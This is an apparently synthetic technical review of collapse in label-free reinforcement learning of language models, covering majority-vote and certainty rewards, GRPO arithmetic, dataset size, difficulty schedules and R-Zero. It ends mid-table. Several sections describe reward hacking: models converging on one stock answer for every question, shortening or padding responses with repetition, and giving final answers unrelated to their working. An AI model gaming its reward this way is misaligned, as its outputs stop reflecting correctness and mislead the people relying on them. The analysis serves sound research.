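# Safeguards against collapse in label-free reinforcement learning

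## What label-free reinforcement learning is and why it collapses

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a large language model on rewards computed from the model's own outputs, without known correct answers. It is a variant of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and some papers call it unsupervised RLVR. RLVR is behind much of the recent improvement of language models in mathematics and programming. In RLVR, the model attempts a question with a known answer, a program compares the two answers, and the training algorithm makes correct responses more probable. RLVR therefore needs questions with checked answers, which take experts a lot of work to produce and are hardest to get in fields where a model has caught up with the experts. A label-free method replaces the known answer with something else, often the model's own most frequent answer.

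Surprisingly, a model can improve in this way, but the improvement tends not to last. Accuracy usually rises at first, about as fast as in training with known answers, and then falls while the reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this second stage collapse. Much of it is caused by the arithmetic of a single training step.

### Rollouts and advantages

The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a question $x$. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of questions, samples several complete responses to each (the rollouts), gives every rollout a reward and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, use a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for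 the same question. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of that rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The full objective also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, which discourages large changes based on one batch. It can also subtract a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

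GRPO computes advantages only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If all eight rollouts for a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the question adds nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty.

### Two families of intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is one that the algorithm computes from the model's outputs or probabilities alone. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into those that measure agreement between rollouts and those that measure the model's certainty within a single rollout.

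The standard example of the first family is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It takes a vote among $N$ rollouts and rewards those that agree with the winner:

$$r(x, y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j) = a], \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in the response $y$. The winning answer serves as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has verified it. If five of eight rollouts end in 12 and three in 15, the five get a reward of 1 and the three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29. These values don't depend on which answer is right, so if the right answer is 15, the update makes the three correct rollouts less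 probable.

Rewards of the second family need no vote. Self-certainty, for instance, measures how far the model's prediction for each next token is from a uniform guess:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Entropy-based rewards have the same purpose. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, and the reward is the average entropy with a minus sign in front. The idea is an old one: Grandvalet and Bengio used entropy minimization in 2004 to train classifiers on unlabelled data. A certainty reward works on any text, whereas a vote requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, which is easy in mathematics and hard in most other subjects.

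Both families rely on the assumption that the responses a model agrees on, or is sure of, are more often correct. When this assumption holds, the reward is a usable proxy for correctness.

### Why the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what such a reward does to the policy over time. They start from the usual objective, in which the policy maximizes its expected reward minus the KL penalty:

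$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

For a fixed reward this has a well-known solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. The majority-vote reward takes only two values, so the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response that ends in the majority answer and 1 for every other response. Now let the current policy be the reference, and let $p$ be the total probability that it gives to the majority answer. After a full update the new probability $p'$ is

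$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{p'}{1 - p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

Each full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink, but their ratios to one another stay the same.

He and colleagues prove a theorem about repeating this step. It assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is plausible when the number of rollouts is large, and that every update raises that answer's probability $p$. Then $p$ converges geometrically to 1 at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, and the policy converges to the starting policy restricted to responses that end in the first majority answer. The proof uses a stronger form of the second assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the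 distance to the optimum. The stated rate is exact only if every update reaches the optimum. In real training, each gradient step covers only part of the distance, so convergence is slower but has the same end point.

For example, suppose the majority answer to a question is wrong and starts with a probability of 0.40, while the correct answer starts at 0.35 and other wrong answers share the remaining 0.25. Suppose also that the odds of the majority answer double at each step.

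| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers | Chance that 8 rollouts include a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 34% |

At the start, the model is nearly as likely to give the correct answer as its most common wrong one, and almost every group of eight rollouts contains a correct answer. Four steps later, two in three groups contain none. From then on, even a perfect grader would often have no correct rollout to reward, so the loss of variety matters as well as the loss of accuracy. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been correct, the same four steps would have raised accuracy on the question from 40% to 91%.

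The fourth column matters for reward accuracy, which researchers monitor during such runs. Reward accuracy is how often a rollout gets the reward that the true answer would have given it. When the majority is wrong, both the majority rollouts and the correct ones get the wrong reward. Only the remaining wrong answers are rewarded correctly, with 0. In the example, reward accuracy therefore drops from 25% to 4%, although the pseudo-label is wrong throughout the run.

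To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics questions, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose at each of the first ten steps. On one question, its share was 12.7% at the first step, 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The odds, calculated from the shares, did not grow by a constant factor. They grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step in the steepest stretch and only about 1.14 per step over the last thirty. The derivation is right that the majority answer's share rises toward 100%, but exponential growth in the odds is an idealization, especially since He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs.

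In a second experiment, He and colleagues used a certainty reward, the average log-probability of the tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, separately on each of 25 questions for 100 epochs. For 22 questions, the model's most probable response became more probable, but its correctness did not change. They offer a proof sketch instead of a theorem for certainty rewards in general, and the sketch excludes self-certainty, which can score an improbable response as highly as a probable one.

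### The rise and fall of accuracy

On a large set of questions, the gains outweigh the losses for a time. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems, and ran the same training with the true answers for comparison. They tested both models on three American mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 responses per problem. Early in training, the model trained without labels matched the model trained with them, and at times did better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and the test scores declined. Entropy fell faster than in training with the true answers.

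Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had already observed the same pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a different algorithm, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated, whereas with true answers it kept improving slowly. Test accuracy collapsed abruptly, and at the same point the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Accuracy also fell in training on an easier set of 12,000 problems, after more than two passes through the data.

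To rule out bad settings as the cause of collapse, He and colleagues varied four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Two of them made a large difference for majority voting. Splitting each batch of rollouts into many small updates, so that later updates used votes from an outdated policy, led to collapse within 20 steps. Using more rollouts per question also hastened collapse. The run with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and the run with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable through one pass of the data. A larger sample makes the vote a more reliable estimate of the model's most probable answer, which, according to He and colleagues, strengthens the pull towards that answer. A sampling temperature of 1.0 worked best, since lower values sharpened the policy too early and a higher one reduced peak accuracy.

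The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, postponed collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to oscillation between the reward and the penalty, but the formula above suggests a simpler reason, which is that the penalty was too weak. At the optimum, a penalty tied to the fixed starting policy limits the odds of the majority answer to $e^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value. For $\beta = 0.005$ that factor is $e^{200}$, far too large to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also used a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and their model still collapsed.

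When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude from this, in the version published at the ICLR conference, that the pattern "may reflect a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem". This cautious wording fits the evidence better than their claim elsewhere that collapse is inevitable, because the extended run used one small model and one dataset, and runs on 128 or fewer questions did not collapse within their 600 steps. The tuning does show that the algorithm's ordinary settings can delay collapse, from a few dozen steps to several hundred, but that none of them prevented it on a large dataset.

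The five rewards did not fail alike. He and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass of the data. A vote looks only at the final answer, so the model cannot raise its reward by manipulating individual tokens.
- **Shortening.** One reward is simply the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Every additional token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 50 tokens earns almost two hundred times the reward of one with 100, and the model drifts towards answers too brief to contain any reasoning.
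- **Repetition.** The two entropy-based rewards average over the tokens, so length no longer costs anything. Repeated text is highly predictable, and the model pads its responses with it to bring the average entropy down.

He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probabilities over the length would probably stop the shortening. It might, but one of the two rewards that ended in repetition is exactly that average, so the change would replace one failure with another. The mild verdict on self-certainty is also uncertain. Rahman et al. tested it on several Qwen and Llama models with 1,024 training questions, and it collapsed in every setting. Even a math-specialized model that held up well under majority voting collapsed after about 200 steps.

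### One answer to every question

Sharpening alone does not explain how accuracy can fall to zero. The theorem covers one question at a time. If it described all of training, the model would settle on its first majority answer to each question and would never correct the ones that were wrong. Accuracy on the training set would level off at the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, which is normally higher than its single-response accuracy.

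Actual runs have done both worse and better than the theorem predicts. In one test, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, froze the resulting votes and trained on them for 1,024 updates. The model came to agree completely with the frozen votes, but its accuracy on the three competitions, whose questions were not in the training set, dropped to zero. In another test, TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Single responses were then correct 68.1% of the time, while a vote among 1,024 responses of the untrained model had been correct on 50.8% of the problems. Training could not have converged to 68.1% if every initial majority answer had stayed the same. Both results probably occurred because all questions share the parameters of one network, so an update on one question changes the answers to others, for better or worse.

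Sharing also lets a model earn reward without doing any mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the majority-vote reward measures only consistency, so a policy that gives the same response to every question is optimal under it. Such a policy may be easier to find in training than one that solves the problems. When they read the outputs of their own collapsed model, they found almost random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question.

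Rahman and colleagues observed a less garbled version of this state. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a vote among 16 rollouts as the label. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They reproduce two responses from step 846. One question asks how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to make a solution with a sucrose mole fraction of 0.0348. The model multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole and correctly gets 68.4 g. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a friction of $k\omega$, and the model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer, and both earn the full reward of 1.0 because all the other rollouts also end in 0.

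The two responses show that the model could still do the chemistry and the mechanics but that its stated answers no longer followed from its working, though two examples cannot show how common this was. They are also hard to reconcile with the theorem's first assumption, because 0 is very unlikely to have been the model's original majority answer for both a mass of sugar and a formula in $\tau_0$ and $k$. The majority answer must have changed during training. It is unlikely to change back under GRPO, because when every rollout in a group has a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the vote provides no gradient to move the model away from that answer.

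## Testing whether a model and a dataset can bear label-free training

A majority-vote reward pushes the model towards the answer it already prefers, so the result depends first on how often that answer is right. With two possible answers, a vote among very many responses is right when the model answers correctly more than half the time, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. With more possible answers, the correct one can win with a smaller share, as long as no wrong answer is more common. In both cases the model must favour the correct answer, and whether it does depends on the questions as much as on the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so a model that improves on one set may fail on a harder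 one.

Counting wrong majorities may not be enough, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the conditions for success unsettled and looks for them in whole batches instead of single questions. On this view, success depends on whether the errors in the vote's rewards have a component that the questions share. Averaging over a batch would largely cancel errors in different directions, but a shared error would accumulate.

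### The number of questions

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per batch, so each question in the smallest set was used 600 times and most questions in the largest set only once. The runs on 32 and 128 questions stayed stable, but those on 512 or more ended in reward hacking, meaning the vote reward diverged from true accuracy. Across three random seeds, none of the runs on 32 questions collapsed and all of the runs on 512 did.

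He and colleagues propose that a small set causes local overfitting, in which the model memorizes answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 questions and about twice that on 512. These figures are compatible with the explanation but don't establish it. The divergence was averaged over the training questions only, so it cannot show whether behaviour on other questions changed less. The small divergence also has a simpler explanation. On 32 questions the vote soon became nearly unanimous, and GRPO gives unanimous groups zero advantages, so the updates should have shrunk to almost nothing. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree.

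Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a rival explanation, which also accounts for models that end up giving one answer to every question. Some parameters affect a single question, while others shift all answers in the same direction, for instance by making a particular number more likely. With $N$ questions, the parameters specific to one question receive $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive all of it. Majority voting amplifies a small shared shift as long as the model is undecided on most questions. In Ding's simplest case, with two possible answers and three rollouts, "undecided" means that the preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. Above that level the shift dies away. A larger set keeps the model undecided for longer, so the shift has more time to grow, and collapse sets in above a critical number of questions:

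$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random shift that starts the process, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly each answer depends on the shared parameters. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a question sharpens at its initial confidence $a$, and $F^{*}$ is that speed at the edge of the undecided range. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$, raising the initial confidence in the preferred answers from 54% to 75% raised the critical number from 189 questions to 8,740.

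Ding then trained a small Transformer without labels to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version of the network with no shared direction in its output never collapsed, but it did collapse once one was added back. Forecasts from the network's initial state were much less successful. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no more often than predicting collapse every time, and one network with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the formula can explain why larger sets are riskier but cannot give a safe size for a particular model. In the theory, a confident model resists collapse whether its answers are right or wrong, so surviving a long run does not prove that the model has learned anything correct.

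Comparing whole datasets adds little. He et al. trained the same model for one pass through sets of about 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 mathematics problems, and clear reward hacking appeared only with the two largest. But a pass through the largest set takes seven times as many updates as a pass through the smallest, so the length of training could explain the result just as well.

### Training on the test questions

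In test-time training, a model adapts to the questions it has to answer, usually a small set. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, for comparison, on DAPO-17k, with a batch size of 40 in both runs. On the AMC problems, the vote reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy improved on AMC 2023 and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. On DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell as usual.

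They call test-time training a safe application, meaning only that the model keeps its general ability. Even training on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong caused no collapse. But the model's answers to the 40 questions may still be wrong. Where the initial majority answer is wrong, training will probably make the model give that answer more consistently.

How much accuracy label-free training can add depends on the starting model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, TTRL raised the single-response accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 48.9%, well above the 37.3% that the untrained model reached by voting among 1,024 responses. The 7-billion-parameter version also ended well above its untrained model's vote. But the smaller model's vote was already right on more than a third of the problems before training, and a model with hardly any correct majorities would start from a much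 worse position.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use collapse to test the model. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under the majority-vote reward. Reward accuracy gets that low only when almost every majority answer is wrong and the model gives hardly any other wrong answers, so the threshold marks complete failure.

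He et al. applied the test to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 8 rollouts per question and mini-batches of 1 to speed up collapse. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The researchers also trained each model for one pass through DAPO-17k with the true answers and measured its gain on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the researchers report a strong correlation. The order of the models stayed fairly stable when they changed the number of rollouts or the mini-batch size. However, the seven models fall into two distant groups, with no collapses between steps 22 and 112. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the test separates weak models from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

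The researchers estimate that the test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for full training with true answers. The estimate assumes 32 questions per step, but the default in their experiments was 64, which would halve the reduction. The reduction is also smaller for good models. At 32 questions per step, the model that lasted 195 steps worked through 6,240 questions, only 2.7 times fewer than the about 17,000 in the full run.

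He and colleagues list the test as requiring no true answers, but reward accuracy cannot be computed without them, and the formula in their appendix uses the known answer to every question. Finding the collapse step therefore requires labels, even though the training does not. The vote reward alone cannot identify that step, because it also approached 1 in the healthy run on 32 questions. The answers are used only to estimate a percentage, so a modest labelled sample would be enough.

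Other predictors need no training run, or only a very short one. Entropy can be measured without answers, but the evidence conflicts on whether high entropy is good. In the experiments of He and colleagues, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports the opposite relation for 15 runs from five checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. Higher entropy before reinforcement learning went with a higher peak pass@10 (rank correlation 0.69), and entropy at step 10 predicted the peak better (0.82). Both results can hold, since pass@10 rewards variety and the second comparison stays within one series of checkpoints, but entropy alone is then a poor basis for deciding whether to train.

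Pass@k needs labels and has a mixed record as well. He et al. found that the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 was a less reliable predictor of gains than the collapse step, and pass@k is uninformative on multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will always include the right option. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) views it more favorably because checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards. That relation would appear even if training added the same amount to every checkpoint, so it is little help in predicting which of them will gain most.

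### Differences between models

In a comparison of two model families on DAPO-17k, He and colleagues found that the model's earlier training made a large difference under majority voting:

| Model | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Failed by step 40 |
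| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | SFT | Improved at first, collapsed later |

Not every kind of fine-tuning helped in the wider set of 11 models. Among the Qwen models, a version specialized in mathematics was also stable, but the general instruction-tuned version reached a vote reward of 1.0 by step 180, just like the base model. Every Llama version collapsed, though the instruction-tuned one lasted longest.

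Smaller models stayed stable for longer than larger ones in two comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards, but two pairs are weak evidence for this. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that majority voting no longer collapsed immediately with a stronger starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, but still declined late in training.

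### Preparing a model that fails

To investigate the reason for such differences, Rahman and colleagues tested models with three kinds of weak supervision: very few labelled questions, partly wrong labels and intrinsic rewards. Their main measure is the saturation step, the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Models that saturated late also improved on new questions. Trained on eight mathematics questions with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps and gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

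The models that learned slowly also tolerated wrong labels better. When Rahman and colleagues replaced true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models deteriorated once 50% were corrupted, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Tolerance for wrong labels therefore seems to depend on familiarity with the subject rather than on the model family. With majority voting on 1,024 questions, only the math-specialized Qwen model improved and stayed stable.

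Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, even though Llama was among the models that failed. They were also less faithful, meaning that the working often did not support the final answer even when that answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to judge faithfulness, and its ratings agreed only moderately to well with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65 and 0.75).

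One experiment tested whether better preparation would help by varying two things in Llama-3.2-3B-Base before reinforcement learning. Some versions received further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All versions then received SFT on the same 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. In reinforcement learning with majority voting, only the versions trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. Further pretraining made their improvement much larger, but further pretraining followed by SFT on solutions alone failed.

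This is the most practical result for someone whose model collapses, but it still requires labels. The researchers kept only reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. They also used true answers to select the questions for reinforcement learning, dropping those the model got right in all 16 attempts or in none. An unfiltered set would probably contain more questions where the majority answer is wrong.

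### A short pilot

These results suggest running a pilot with a small number of checked answers. The pilot's thresholds are rough because nearly all the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

1. Draw 100 to 200 questions at random from the intended training set and establish their correct answers. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 200 about 7.
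2. Sample 32 responses to each question from the untrained model. Compare the accuracy of the vote with the average accuracy of single responses. If the vote is no better, sharpening has little to offer and training is hard to justify.
3. Check in a sample of responses whether the working supports the final answer. If it often doesn't, fine-tune the model on correct reasoning traces and repeat the second step.
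4. Train a copy of the model for about 200 steps with 8 rollouts and mini-batches of 1, and measure reward accuracy on the labelled questions every 10 steps. Draw the batches from the full training set, since a run on the labelled questions alone might look stable only because there are so few of them. Failure within about 20 steps would put the model alongside the three weakest that He and colleagues tested.
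5. If the task has no more than about 128 questions, train on all of them. For a larger set, plan a run that can stop early and keep the labelled questions out of it for monitoring. Training in small chunks is another option that Ding proposes, but it is untested.

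## Choosing training questions by difficulty

Even for a model that passes such a pilot, some questions in a large set will help more than others, and some will do harm. Without answers, the obvious way to choose questions is by vote share, the fraction of rollouts that give the most common answer. A high share usually means that the question is easy for the model and its majority answer is right, but also that the model has little left to learn from it. The model has more to learn from questions on which its rollouts disagree, but the pseudo-labels for those questions are more often wrong.

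The GRPO formula shows the size of this trade-off. Suppose that three questions get 20 rollouts each, and that 19, 12 and 4 of these give the majority answer:

| Vote share | Advantage of a majority rollout | Advantage of any other rollout | Average size of the advantages | Possible rise in accuracy if the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.23 | −4.36 | 0.44 | 5 points |
| 0.60 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0.98 | 40 points |
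| 0.20 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 80 points |

The first question gives the smallest update, and often none. At a vote share of 0.95, about two in three groups of eight rollouts are unanimous, and at 0.99 more than nine in ten are. The second question gives the largest update, but its label is less certain. The third question has the least reliable label, yet each majority rollout gets almost nine times the advantage it would get on the first. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) attributes this hazard to GRPO's normalization, which amplifies the update towards a wrong majority answer. A training algorithm can reject such weak votes as they arise, but a difficulty filter acts earlier by keeping the question out of training.

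### The easiest third of DAPO

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that models collapse sooner on harder data, so they tested the cautious choice of training on easy questions. They sampled 32 responses to each of the 17,398 DAPO problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training it. They then made two subsets, each with about 5,800 problems, or a third of the total. One contained the problems with the highest true pass rates, and the other contained those with the highest vote shares. Only the second can be made without labels. They trained the model on each subset for three epochs with the majority-vote reward.

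Neither run collapsed. On the full set, majority voting had peaked at about 75% of the final performance of ground-truth training, then declined. On the easy subsets, it reached a level that Shafayat and colleagues call comparable to ground-truth training on the full set. They plot the curves without stating the scores, so the exact percentage is unknown. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on the same subsets either, even though the smaller model had ranked the questions.

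Vote share worked about as well as the true pass rate, but the model that ranked the questions specializes in mathematics. Vote share cannot distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, so a weaker model's "easiest" third would probably contain more questions whose majority answer is wrong.

Training may have been stable more because the updates were small than because the labels were better. The average vote reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model did not learn to exploit the reward. The small size of the subset is a less likely explanation, since He and colleagues saw collapse on sets of only 512 questions. RLOO may also have helped, because it does not divide by the standard deviation, so nearly unanimous questions weigh less in its updates than they would under GRPO.

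The runs were also fairly short. With the default of 16 questions per step, three epochs on a third of DAPO take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as the full-set run took to peak. But on the easier set of 12,000 problems, the same model collapsed only after more than 1,500 steps, or two epochs. The runs on the easy third ended before that point, and Shafayat and colleagues concede that collapse "can still happen if one trains more".

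### Schedules from easy to hard

A fixed easy subset permanently excludes the questions from which the model could learn most, while a schedule only postpones them. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) divide the training questions into five preset difficulty levels and train from easiest to hardest. They also skip any question on which no two of the eight rollouts agree, and add questions that a language model wrote for each level.

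The benefit was large for a weak model and negligible for a strong one. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 23.4% on MATH-500 before training, 0% after ordinary TTRL and 32.8% with the full method, close to the 33.8% it reached with true answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% with TTRL alone and 74.0% with the full method. Roy and colleagues found that early groups of rollouts from the smallest model often contained no correct answer, so its majority answer was unlikely to be right on hard questions.

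In Roy and colleagues' ablation with the smallest model, accuracy fell to 30.7% without the skipping rule, 24.5% without the extra questions and 20.1% without the schedule. The last figure is below the untrained model's accuracy. The description suggests that they removed the components cumulatively, but the last variant would then be ordinary TTRL, which scored zero. They therefore more likely removed one component at a time, in which case the schedule contributed about 13 points and the extra questions about 8.

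The same model also did worse as its training data widened from levels 1–2 to levels 1–5 without a schedule, and it nearly collapsed on levels 1–4. Each extension presumably also enlarged the dataset, so this result does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

### Recomputing difficulty during training

Preset levels require someone to have graded the questions, and they don't reflect which questions are hard for a particular model. *DiSCTT* (Moradi and Mudur, 2026) instead sorts questions by the model's vote share. It samples eight responses per question. If at least 45% agree (four or more), it uses the question for supervised fine-tuning on a solution that ends in the majority answer. It uses the remaining questions for reinforcement learning. Each training cycle consists of two epochs of fine-tuning and ten of reinforcement learning, after which the algorithm samples new responses and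 sorts the questions again.

This method therefore applies reinforcement learning to the questions with the weakest majorities, the opposite of training on the easiest third. A rollout must still give the majority answer to receive a reward, but the reward is higher if its reasoning stays relevant to the question and differs from that of the other rollouts with the same answer.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 58.1% over six benchmarks with this method and 47.8% with TTRL. In three comparisons on different models and datasets, the method also needed 32% to 46% less computation, because fine-tuning takes much less than reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, fine-tuning alone improved results on the three easier levels but not the two hardest, while reinforcement learning alone improved results slowly on all five. Combining them produced faster improvement and better results at every level. These tests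 compare training methods and do not show whether recomputing the split is better than fixing it at the start.

Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the reward, while splitting the questions by difficulty seems mainly to have saved computation. With only the majority-vote part of the reward, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 62.8% on MATH-500, slightly above TTRL's 60.6%. Adding the term for different reasoning raised this to 73.4%, and adding the relevance term raised it to 75.0%. The method also beat TTRL on AIME 2024, by 23.7% to 17.1%, even though about 97% of the questions went to reinforcement learning and there was almost no split.

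### Generating questions with 50% agreement

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start without any questions. They make two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the Challenger earns the reward

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. Here $\hat{p}$ is the vote share. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all do. For the three example questions above, it would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4.

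The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the Solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers match the majority. Of the three examples, only the one with a share of 0.60 would pass. The upper limit removes questions the Solver can learn little from, and the lower limit removes questions that are probably ambiguous or have unreliable labels.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a lower bound on the KL divergence between the Solver $S_\phi$ and the optimal policy $S^*$:

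$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_\phi \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{2\beta^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, which is largest at $\hat{p} = 0.5$. When $\hat{p}$ is the true success rate, this is a reason to expect faster learning from questions near $\hat{p} = 0.5$. With pseudo-labels, $\hat{p}$ measures only agreement with the majority, and the optimal policy favours the majority answer. The bound then indicates how far training can move the Solver towards that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

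Targeting difficulty improved the results. Across four base models, average mathematics scores were 1.5 to 4.9 points higher with questions from a trained Challenger than with questions from an untrained one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average more, to 45.8, so for mathematics, variety among the questions mattered at least as much as the filter.

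The Solver improved for three rounds of 15 steps each and then declined. Huang and colleagues checked 500 pseudo-labels at each stage with Google's Gemini model:

| Solver steps | Mathematics average, Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – |
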